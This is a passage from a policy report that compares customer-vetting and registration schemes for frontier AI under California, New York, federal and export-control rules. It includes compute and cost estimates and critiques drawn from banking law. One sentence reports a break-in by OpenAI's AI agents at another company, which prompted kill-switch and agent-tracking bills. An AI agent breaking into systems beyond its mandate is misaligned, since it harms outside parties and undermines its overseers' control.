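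The senators limited the scheme to the extreme dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Before releasing a model, a developer would need a licence that determined how widely it could share the model. Officials might allow anyone to download a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. Vetting would then be a condition of the licence, much as in BIS's chip rule of January 2026, and the developer of a dangerous model would have to run checks like those in Anthropic's cyber programme.

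The framework was a few pages long and left open whether an existing department or a new agency would run the system. The senators turned it into a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

#### SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed, was the only one of the five proposals to reach a governor. It would have required the operator of a large cluster to collect a customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose before the customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to quickly shut down the machines the customer was using.

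Unlike Biden's order, SB 1047 would have required cluster operators in California to vet American customers as well as foreign ones. The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance. The Attorney General could have requested the operator's records and compared them with these statements. But the bill did not create a register that an operator could consult, so the comparison would have depended on an official deciding to make it.

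Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that could be just as dangerous. His objection was to the threshold, which both halves of the bill shared, and his veto message did not single out the customer checks.

### What lawmakers kept

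Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and put duties only on developers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. The bill dropped the customer checks and the requirement that cluster operators be able to shut customers down.

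SB 53 did not create a register either. Developers publish documents on their own websites and do not have to register with the state first. A cloud company in California has no duty to vet a large customer and no official list to check it against.

The main federal texts of 2026 also concentrate on developers.

| Text | Customer checks | Registration | Which large developers it covers | Status in December 2026 |
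|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | None | None | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | None in the official summary | None in the official summary | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Developers and their owners | 10^26 operations, plus $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Apparently still before a House committee |
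| Anthropic's draft bill | None reported | Outside evaluators | In the framework behind it, 10^25 operations plus a test of revenue or spending | Private draft |

#### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages. According to *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside organisations to audit them. The nearest thing to a registry is a trial programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would create a template for documenting models, with fields for the model's name, developer, release date and training data cutoff date. A model registry would need several of the same fields, but the summary mentions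 no duty to send the completed template to the government.

The summary lists no duty on cloud companies to vet their customers, but it includes a study of how well existing protections secure data centres and model weights.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill in July 2026, which FAI, a think tank, describes as the result of the earlier draft. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes registration. Under it, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee.

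The federal statement would cover much the same contact and ownership details as New York's, but developers would have to renew it every year instead of every two. The penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. A full year of penalties would total about $3.65 million, or roughly 1% of average yearly AI spending for the smallest company that would have to register.

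The financial test would also cover more start-ups than New York's, which requires more than $500 million in revenue in one year. A developer would need more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in spending on AI. A laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing would still not have to register, but it would have to publish a report when it released a frontier model.

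This is a register of companies, like New York's. Commerce would publish the list of developers that had filed, so a cloud company could check whether a customer had filed. The list would not show which models the customer had registered or how much compute it planned to use, so the cloud company could not use it to detect a developer that enrolled and then concealed a training run. A customer might also be missing from the list because it fell below the financial threshold.

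The filing deadline would also limit the check, because a developer would have 90 days to file after first qualifying as large. A large cluster can finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so a new developer could complete its first frontier model before it had to file.

The bill could lead companies to vet customers, though it does not require them to. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could order its development or use suspended or restricted, and the order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". A developer told to keep a model from companies in a certain country would have to find out which of its users belonged to those companies. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer, which might include a cloud company that kept supplying the chips. Companies would then have to start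 vetting during an emergency, with little time to build a system for it.

Passage would also override much of what the states have done. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill aims to override. But the preemption clause covers AI developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. A state law requiring cloud companies to vet their customers appears to fall outside it, so California could probably still revive that half of SB 1047.

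LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry shows the bill with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as the senators' bill did two years earlier.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

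In October 2026 Anthropic privately shared its own draft AI safety bill with lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists duties on developers that include testing, public reports and notice of serious incidents. The list does not include customer checks or a register of models.

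The draft follows a policy framework from June, in which Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers certify to the agency every year that they have followed their safety plans. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft and report attempts at distillation. Outsiders who receive a version with weaker safeguards would have to meet security standards. This requirement resembles the conditions in Anthropic's own cyber programme, but it concerns how those outsiders protect the model. The framework's list of developer duties does not include verifying the identity of ordinary customers, so Anthropic vets some of its own customers but does not ask Congress to make its competitors do the same.

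#### Other federal bills

A few other bills contain parts of one of the two approaches. A 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a subtitle on registering foreign AI developers, with a public registry. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, were written mainly with American companies in mind. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go beyond registration. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

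WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bills that followed a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company that summer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down, a duty that SB 1047 had placed on cluster operators as well. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines on tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. These identity checks would cover an agent's maker instead of a cloud company's customer.

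### Vetting and registration on separate tracks

Lawmakers have moved customer checks into export controls, where BIS uses them to keep computing power from Chinese companies, while registration has become part of safety laws for developers. One likely reason is that BIS already had authority over exported chips and could act without Congress. Another is that vetting foreigners meets less resistance at home than vetting American companies. Even so, critics of the 2024 plan to identify every foreign cloud customer doubted that it would stop cyberattacks and feared that it would harm privacy and drive customers away from American providers.

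Customer checks and registration now rarely apply to the same training run. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, it may face several layers of customer checks, but its model will not appear on any American register. An American developer that rents chips in Texas may soon be on New York's list, but no federal rule requires the cloud company to vet the developer or compare its usage with its filings.

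The White House has meanwhile combined early government access to new models with control over their first customers, without a statute for either. An executive order of June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, writes that about 100 approved organisations had early access by August, and that the government had not published how they were chosen. Participation is formally voluntary. Officials can therefore learn about a model and influence who uses it, as the senators proposed in 2024, but no public record shows developers which models qualify or rejected customers why they were turned down.

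## The case against broad mandates of either kind

Some critics of these rules distrust government surveillance in general. Others want to regulate AI but doubt that officials could run the proposed schemes. Their case against customer checks draws largely on the experience of American banks, which have reported on their customers for more than 50 years. Critics of registration mostly ask what a filing requirement might turn into, and whether training compute is a sensible way to decide who must file.

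### The premises of a KYC mandate

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, listed eight premises behind KYC mandates for AI. It does not dispute the first, that Americans are generally free to do business and keep whatever records they like, but it thinks the other seven do not hold for AI. Those are that some transactions carry a higher risk of crime, that other remedies are inadequate, that knowing more about customers allows timely enforcement, that companies can detect the risky transactions precisely, that nobody will misuse the data, that detection leads to enforcement, and that enforcement serves the public.

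In one example, a company wants a business account with an AI developer, and the law requires the developer to monitor customers who do "cyber-related" work. The developer asks how many accounts the company needs, what share will do such work and what the tasks are, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. But testing a network's defences, studying software flaws and installing routine patches could all count as cyber-related. A developer that faces a penalty for missing a dangerous customer will flag every borderline case, and some companies will give up security work to avoid the scrutiny.

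A mandate could use a narrower definition. Anthropic's cyber programme, for example, separates writing exploits from confirming that a flaw is real. But Anthropic can revise these categories whenever its models change, while a regulator usually needs months or years to amend a rule.

The Cato Institute would first try heavier penalties for cybercrime, more money for investigators, and better security practices to limit the harm from a successful attack. It argues that nobody has tested these remedies well enough to justify turning to KYC. But it also warns that the government may waste resources pursuing foreigners whom an American subpoena cannot reach. Heavier penalties would do little to deter those people, whereas a developer can refuse a foreign customer without a court's help.

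The objection that KYC is imprecise is harder to answer. A hospital's security tester and a member of a ransomware gang may type the same request, and if the developer asks who they are, the criminal will lie. The institute concludes that KYC would sort users more by whether they answer honestly than by whether they are criminals.

A developer can ask customers for evidence that is hard to fake, as Anthropic does in the higher tiers of its cyber programme. This is a reasonable request to make of someone who wants a model to write exploits, but a developer could hardly make it of every customer. A criminal the developer turns away can also still download an open-weight model.

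The institute also expects underfunded agencies to avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue start-ups, for which compliance is proportionally more expensive. Large AI companies would then face less competition. The institute fears that a broad mandate might turn developers into agents of the state, since the bank-reporting law already lets the Treasury designate a financial institution as an agent of the government.

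The Cato Institute still accepts that a KYC mandate may make sense when a developer gives a few partners early access to its strongest systems for use in critical areas. Project Glasswing began this way, with about 50 organisations. This exception is harder to apply to the programmes that followed, which also restrict a dangerous capability to people the developer has checked but take applications from thousands of possible users.

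### Privacy and speech

A developer that followed such a mandate would collect descriptions of its customers' security work, which might reveal their product plans or unfixed flaws. The Cato Institute calls the combined logs a honeypot because a hacker or disloyal employee could use them as a list of targets. Banks must keep their records for five years, and the institute expects regulators to want something similar for AI logs.

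Another objection is that broad mandates could put people off asking legitimate questions. Reporters may need a model to explain an exploit for an article, and people who study or protect networks often need similar explanations for their work. If they knew the government might review their questions, many would stop asking or switch to foreign and open-weight models, where no American developer could see the questions.

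American customers may have little constitutional protection. The Cato Institute's *Don't Turn Banks into Citizenship Police* cites the Supreme Court's holding that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, does not protect bank records, because customers have already shared them with the bank. If courts treated prompts the same way, officials could obtain them without a search warrant.

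These objections apply less to vetting cloud customers. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme needs no privacy trade-off because cloud providers already know how much compute each customer uses. That is true of the usage figures, but the scheme would also collect the home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners. Those details are sensitive, though they reveal less about a customer's thinking than its prompts do. An API developer can also check identities without storing every prompt. Or it can let customers store their own data, as Anthropic now does for some businesses, which would spread the logs over many companies and avoid creating a single large target.

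Public resistance has stopped such rules before, at least for a time. In 1999 American bank regulators withdrew proposed "Know Your Customer" rules after widespread opposition, including from the American Civil Liberties Union. Nojeim (1999) presented the ACLU's case to Congress in *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act*. American banks must still verify identities and monitor accounts today.

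### The evidence from banking

The Cato Institute cites the Bank Secrecy Act as evidence that customer data seldom leads to enforcement. It writes that in a single year the Act cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The figures come from another Cato publication, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026). The number of reports matches FinCEN's own count, but the figures for cost and investigations are less reliable.

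The cost is an industry estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Study Reveals Annual Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Totals $61 Billion* (2024). It is based on a survey that the company commissioned, and it covers all kinds of financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and put each bank's direct costs under the Act at between about $14,000 and $21 million a year. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest, which supports the claim that such rules favour big companies.

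The figure of 275 investigations is too low. FinCEN says 11.7% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in the 2025 fiscal year began with a bank report. Anthony applied this share to an estimated total of 2,631 investigations and seems to have counted only those that began with a report of suspicious activity. The IRS (2025) opened 2,792, so about 327 began with a report of any kind. The IRS is also only one of 464 agencies with access to FinCEN's database. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to the reports that year, although FinCEN does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

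Even so, 327 investigations is few for 28.7 million reports. About 21.5 million of these were cash reports, which a bank must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however innocent the reason. Another 4.8 million were suspicious activity reports, which banks file when a transaction looks wrong. Based on FinCEN's percentages, the IRS opened roughly one investigation for every 16,000 suspicious activity reports and one for every 700,000 cash reports. By this rough measure, a report based on someone's judgement was more than 40 times as likely to start a case as an automatic one.

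Officials reply that the reports are more useful later in an investigation. The IRS (2026) says it searched them in 94% of its criminal cases, and that almost 89% of its investigations had a report linked to the main subject. Anthony answers that if investigators mainly need the data once they already suspect someone, they could get a warrant for it. In GAO's survey for its 2020 report, however, investigators who used the reports said the reports most often helped them identify new subjects or expand existing cases. Law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are, according to a GAO finding that MeriTalk quotes, so more precise evidence is scarce.

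The cash reports fare worst. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to look at only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have reached about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports filed each year by at least 90%. The Treasury now accepts part of this criticism. When FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to let banks concentrate on higher risks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had long measured success by "the volume of paperwork".

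#### A law that banks could ignore

In its early years the Act had the opposite problem. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) found that after ten years investigators made little use of the reports and nobody knew how many banks complied. Inspectors had found violations at fewer than 2% of institutions, but their checks were cursory or non-existent, and other studies suggested that banks were failing to report many transactions. GAO advised Congress to repeal the reporting rules unless the Treasury could soon show they were worth the cost.

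By the end of 1984 the Treasury had fined only seven institutions, for a total of about $800,000. In February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with foreign banks, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Its fine was only about 0.04% of that sum, but the publicity frightened other banks. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) reports that monthly cash reports rose from about 59,000 in 1984 to 255,000 in December 1985. Officials credited the increase to tougher enforcement, though GAO did not test this.

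The government was not ready for the extra reports. By March 1986 it had a backlog of 1.3 million, and investigators could not search reports the IRS had received after October 1985. An AI agency that suddenly began to enforce a neglected reporting duty might have the same problem.

#### Splitting payments

Criminals also responded to the reporting limit by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. In 1986 federal appeals courts still disagreed about whether it was illegal. Congress later made it a crime, and in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up related transactions. The Cato Institute says this cycle of evasion and new rules would be worse in AI, because users can cheaply spread their work over several accounts, developers or open-weight models.

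But structuring leaves traces. Banks reported suspected cases about 1.25 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. They can also legally share information with each other about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Egan and Heim wanted a similar arrangement for cloud companies. Without one, an AI developer sees only the part of a project that passes through its own accounts.

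### A few dozen customers or millions

Most of the banking evidence counts against automatic reports above a low, fixed limit. It is less relevant to the value of knowing a customer's identity. The November 2026 remote-access rule, for example, lets sellers keep most customer records themselves unless BIS asks for them. The objections are also stronger for some customers than for others.

| Objection | A few dozen large compute customers | Millions of API users |
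|---|---|---|
| Risky business is hard to define | A provider can measure chips and hours, though not intent | The same request may be legitimate or criminal |
| Reports overwhelm officials | Staff could read every file | Most alarms would be false |
| People split up their activity | Dividing a training run among providers makes it slower and harder | A second account costs little |
| Small companies pay most | Most customers spend tens of millions of dollars | Small firms and independent researchers need access too |
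| The data are sensitive | Files hold mainly ownership details and usage totals | Prompts may reveal research or unrepaired flaws |

False alarms are a problem partly because honest users far outnumber criminals. Suppose a developer has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are criminals, and uses a check that flags 99% of criminals and 1% of honest users. The check would flag 990 criminals and 99,990 honest people, so about 99% of the alarms would be false. Applied to 40 compute customers, the same check would flag fewer than one honest company on average, and an official could spend a week investigating each company flagged.

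Actual monitoring may be less accurate than this. Napier AI, which sells compliance software, cites a GAO example of a bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Those alerts led to 60 investigations and nine suspicious activity reports.

A compute scheme keeps these advantages only while few customers exceed its threshold, which is why Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews. If BIS left the limit in its remote-access rule unchanged for decades, as the Treasury did with its $10,000 limit, most of the files would eventually be on ordinary businesses.

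The same reasoning favours checking the API users who want a dangerous capability over identifying every user. A developer would then review thousands of applicants closely instead of running a light check on millions of accounts.

### Objections to registration

The academic critics of registration include Cuéllar, who joined Hadfield and O'Reilly in 2023 in calling for a national model registry. He co-wrote *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Guha and colleagues warn that computer scientists' proposals may be illegal or infeasible, and that lawyers' proposals may be technically impossible.

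Their sharpest criticism is of licensing. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a brief on the same research, says licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to establish. Licensing might also burden smaller developers, obstruct useful safety research and give a few rich companies more market power. The brief adds that many of these concerns apply to registration too.

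**Registration may become licensing.** An agency that holds a list of developers can easily start setting conditions for staying on it. China's filing system already works much like a licence, and New York bars large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement. The history of bank reporting also suggests that filing duties grow. GAO notes that over 50 years Congress and the Treasury have required more kinds of institution to file cash reports and to include more information in them.

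McKernon and colleagues reply that a government can register models without claiming the power to approve them. The law could help keep registration separate from approval by requiring officials to accept any complete and truthful filing. A later legislature could still change that law, but it could also create a licensing system without a registry.

Registers can also shrink. The United States built a register of companies' beneficial owners, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the entities that had to file. GAO found that searches by the six federal agencies in a pilot programme had already fallen sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026, and three of the agencies left the pilot. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption. An AI register could lose its value in the same way if a new administration exempted most developers.

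**Filings may expose trade secrets.** Details of a model's size, data and design could help a rival. McKernon and colleagues propose keeping entries confidential and leaving out the most sensitive details, which limits the harm from a leak. Governments can also more easily justify collecting a few facts they will use than a full technical description they might need one day.

**Rules may favour incumbents.** Filling in a form costs a small company almost as much as a large one, as the small banks in GAO's study found. For AI, a high threshold largely answers this objection, because a company that can train a frontier model or buy a very large cluster can easily afford the paperwork. The objection is stronger if a register also requires audits or tests, which can cost far more than a form.

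**One country can register only the developers within its reach.** In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin argues that frontier research is spread over dozens of countries, that the knowledge is public and computing power is for sale, and that no government can restrict what capabilities exist. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to a register, because a government can benefit from knowing about domestic models even if it knows little about foreign ones. Export controls also give the United States some influence over who gets the best chips, though much less over what people do with published research.

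### Compute as a measure of risk

Most of these registers use training compute to decide who must file. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized this practice in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

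One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023 with 180 billion parameters. A year later, Meta's Llama 3 outperformed it with only 8 billion. A common estimate of training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. The small Llama is the better model, but its training used about a fifth of the compute. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to the count of training operations. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

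In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but argue that a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. They would use a threshold to decide which developers must notify the government and which models need closer study, then base each model's safeguards on the results of that study.

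This is a good defence of a simple register, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold loses only a few days to paperwork. It is a weaker defence of a licensing system, in which the same mistake could delay a useful product for months. It also does not address dangerous models below the threshold, which developers need not report if the test uses compute alone.

### Regulating the company

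In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, based on something like their annual spending on AI research and development, instead of applying rules to each model above a certain size. In their view, much of the danger comes from how a company conducts itself, including how well it protects its weights and how it uses its models before release. Rules for individual models can miss this conduct, and developers can escape them by improving models with less training compute.

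Company-based rules would also avoid disputes over whether a new version counts as a new model. A developer that spent billions of dollars on AI would have the same duties whether it trained one huge model or twenty smaller ones. Officials could identify such companies from their financial accounts and announcements, and start-ups with modest budgets would not have to file.

The disadvantage of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that a small company may still build something dangerous, such as a specialised biology model. A large group might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count their spending together. The approach best suits the general-purpose models of the richest developers.

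American lawmakers have since moved part of the way towards it. New York registers companies instead of models, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would. Both also keep a compute threshold, so a company that spends heavily on many smaller models would not have to register.

Regulating large AI developers instead of individual models would do little to replace customer checks. A criminal with an API account is not an AI developer, and a foreign laboratory that rents chips may spend too little to count as a large one. Their suppliers would still be best placed to identify them.

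## Which risks each instrument can detect

Supporters of customer checks and of registration often have different dangers in mind. Egan and Heim wanted to know who was renting American chips, while Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to know what the leading companies were building. Seven cases show how far each approach covers the other's concern: a developer with its own cluster, a well-known laboratory that rents compute, a foreign laboratory that rents it abroad, a criminal with an API account, an open-weight model on private machines, a small biological model, and harm from a model that only its developer uses. Each case assumes that everyone required to vet or file does so honestly and on time.

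### Two thresholds with different aims

Several of these cases depend on how much computing power triggers a check or a filing. The time a training run takes is:

seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed)

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the times are:

| Hardware | 10^23 operations (proposed US threshold for biological models) | 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 10^26 operations (usual US threshold) |
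|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 758 H100s (12 million TPP) | 4 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 101,000 H100s (10^20 operations a second) | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1.1 million H100s | 4 minutes | 6.4 hours | 2.7 days |

The register that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, so an entry would have identified a company that could train a frontier model in about a month.

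A customer using the remote-access rule's limit of 12 million TPP would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit makes little sense as a way to find frontier training. It makes more sense as a cap on how much American computing power companies from listed countries can use for any purpose, including running existing models.

For that purpose, 758 chips provide substantial capacity. By a common estimate, producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 10^10 operations per token. Even at 10% of full speed, 758 H100s could produce roughly 100 billion tokens a day. The limit is also lower than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS chose not to enforce and has now withdrawn. That rule allowed 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence, according to National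 Law Review.

Cluster registration and remote access need different limits. A cluster register that used the remote-access limit of 758 H100s would cover universities and many ordinary companies. Raising the remote-access limit to the register's 101,000 H100s would let a Chinese company rent 100,000 of them in Malaysia and train a frontier model in a month.

The cluster threshold has also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures clusters by converting their chips into an equivalent number of H100s, based on speed. By this measure, the largest cluster in September 2024, when BIS proposed the threshold, was Colossus 1 in Memphis, at about 100,000 H100s, almost exactly the threshold. The computing power of the largest cluster has since doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's estimates and projections put about 30 sites worldwide above the threshold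 by the end of 2026. Only about a dozen companies own these sites, so officials could still read every filing, but being registered would no longer distinguish the companies at the frontier.

### Developers with their own clusters

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expected the site to reach the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, more than any other site. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach the equivalent of about a million H100s in October. When these companies train their own models there, they sign no cloud contract, and no supplier asks what the chips are for.

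Epoch AI estimates that five such companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It is less clear how much of it they rent out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the computing they use, used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the time. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, but that half includes computing for companies that pay to use Google's own models.

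Better data exist for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much compute each one used, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows who owns the hardware.

| Developer | Computing power used in December 2025, in H100s | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
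| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 48% of the computing power that these five developers use. Checks on cloud customers would therefore miss roughly half of the total, unless the law also covered in-house use.

Egan and Heim noticed this gap and suggest that large technology companies using AI compute internally could monitor that use and keep records equivalent to a cloud provider's. They expect this would need a new executive order.

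In-house records would help investigators after an accident, but they are of little use as a customer check because the computing division would be vetting colleagues whose names and plans it already knows. Nobody outside the company would learn anything unless the law also required it to report its training runs to the government, which would in effect be registration.

Vetting chip buyers does not fill the gap either, because US vetting rules cover only exports. Google also designs many of its own chips.

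A cluster register covers this case best, and outsiders can already compile part of one. Epoch AI finds large sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its *AI data centers* page reported in September 2026 that the survey covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. A legal duty to file would add the missing sites, the owners' plans, and exact figures in place of estimates.

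The missing sites may include clusters that meet the 10^20 threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about 100 megawatts at full size as the usual minimum for including an American site. Colossus 2 draws up to about 946 megawatts for its computing hardware, or about 860 watts per H100-equivalent of computing capacity. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold would need only about 87 megawatts, so Epoch AI might leave it out.

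### Known laboratories that rent

The largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 was one in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts. Amazon owns it and Anthropic uses it. Amazon already knows who this customer is, so neither Amazon nor the government would learn anything new from checking Anthropic's identity.

A register of clusters alone could mislead officials about who uses the computing power. The 2024 proposal did not require owners to report who rented their machines, so the entry for New Carlisle would have named its owner, Amazon. SpaceXAI has likewise agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. An official who read only the register would attribute to SpaceXAI computing power that a competitor uses.

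The cloud company's bills would show that Anthropic is the user, but not whether it has trained a model large enough to register. A laboratory with computing power equal to 1.19 million H100s running at 40% of full speed performs 10^26 operations every two and a half days, so it would pass that figure more than 140 times a year even if it trained no frontier model. Egan and Heim's running total works for a start-up that approaches the threshold once, but it is useless as a warning for a laboratory of this size.

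Much of the computing billed to an AI developer goes to uses other than final training runs. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development, and about half went to serving users. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. To find a reportable training run in the bills, a provider would have to separate these uses with the methods that Heim and colleagues describe, which are still uncertain.

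Model registration gives officials more direct information than know-your-customer checks, because the laboratory states which model it is training and how much compute the run will take. Officials already know the identity of a well-known company but lack these details.

### Foreign laboratories that rent abroad

Customer checks matter much more when a foreign company uses someone else's data centre. A large site is hard to hide, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud. For example, Epoch AI projected that a data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia would reach the computing power of about 490,000 H100s by October 2026, but its table lists no user.

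A Malaysian register of clusters would record the building and its owner. The tenants' names would come from the operator's customer checks, which American chip sellers must collect under the November 2026 rule. The rule applies to companies from 22 countries under US arms embargoes and from Macau.

Small data centres may also need a licence for their chips. Holland & Knight explain that BIS reads a 2023 rule as requiring one when a company from one of these countries remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 500 H100s that mostly serves one Chinese company could therefore need a licence, even though it is below the limit of 12 million TPP. To apply this test, the operator has to know who owns each customer and how much of the computing power that customer uses.

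The vetting still leaves out three groups, one of which is companies that rent inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, and at 40% of full speed those chips could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. An operator in Malaysia therefore has to know more about a Chinese customer than an operator in Texas does, which is odd. BIS's cloud proposal of January 2024, apparently never finalised, would have covered the Texas customer.

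The rule also does not cover laboratories from friendly countries. A French developer that rents computing power in Norway would not appear in any American customer file, and probably not on any American register. The European Commission would learn of its model if the training exceeded 10^25 operations and the developer offered the model in the EU.

The last group uses chips that the United States does not control. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Neither American instrument would produce a record of such a training run, and only a Chinese rule could require that record.

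### Criminals with API accounts

When a criminal asks a hosted model for help with a break-in, only the company that sells access to the model can connect the suspicious request to a person. The criminal may spend a few hundred dollars and never rent a chip. The cloud company's customer is the developer, which passes every check. A register of clusters contains no information about users, and a model register would at most describe how the developer looks for misuse.

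The company that sells access to a model is not always its developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer other developers' models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to run OpenAI's models this way, mostly at Microsoft, may have added around 25% to OpenAI's total computing in 2025. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines. If only developers had to vet users, a criminal could buy access to the same model from a cloud company, so a mandate would have to cover everyone who sells access.

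Identity checks and monitoring would still detect only part of this crime, but none of the other four instruments would detect any of it.

### Open-weight models on private machines

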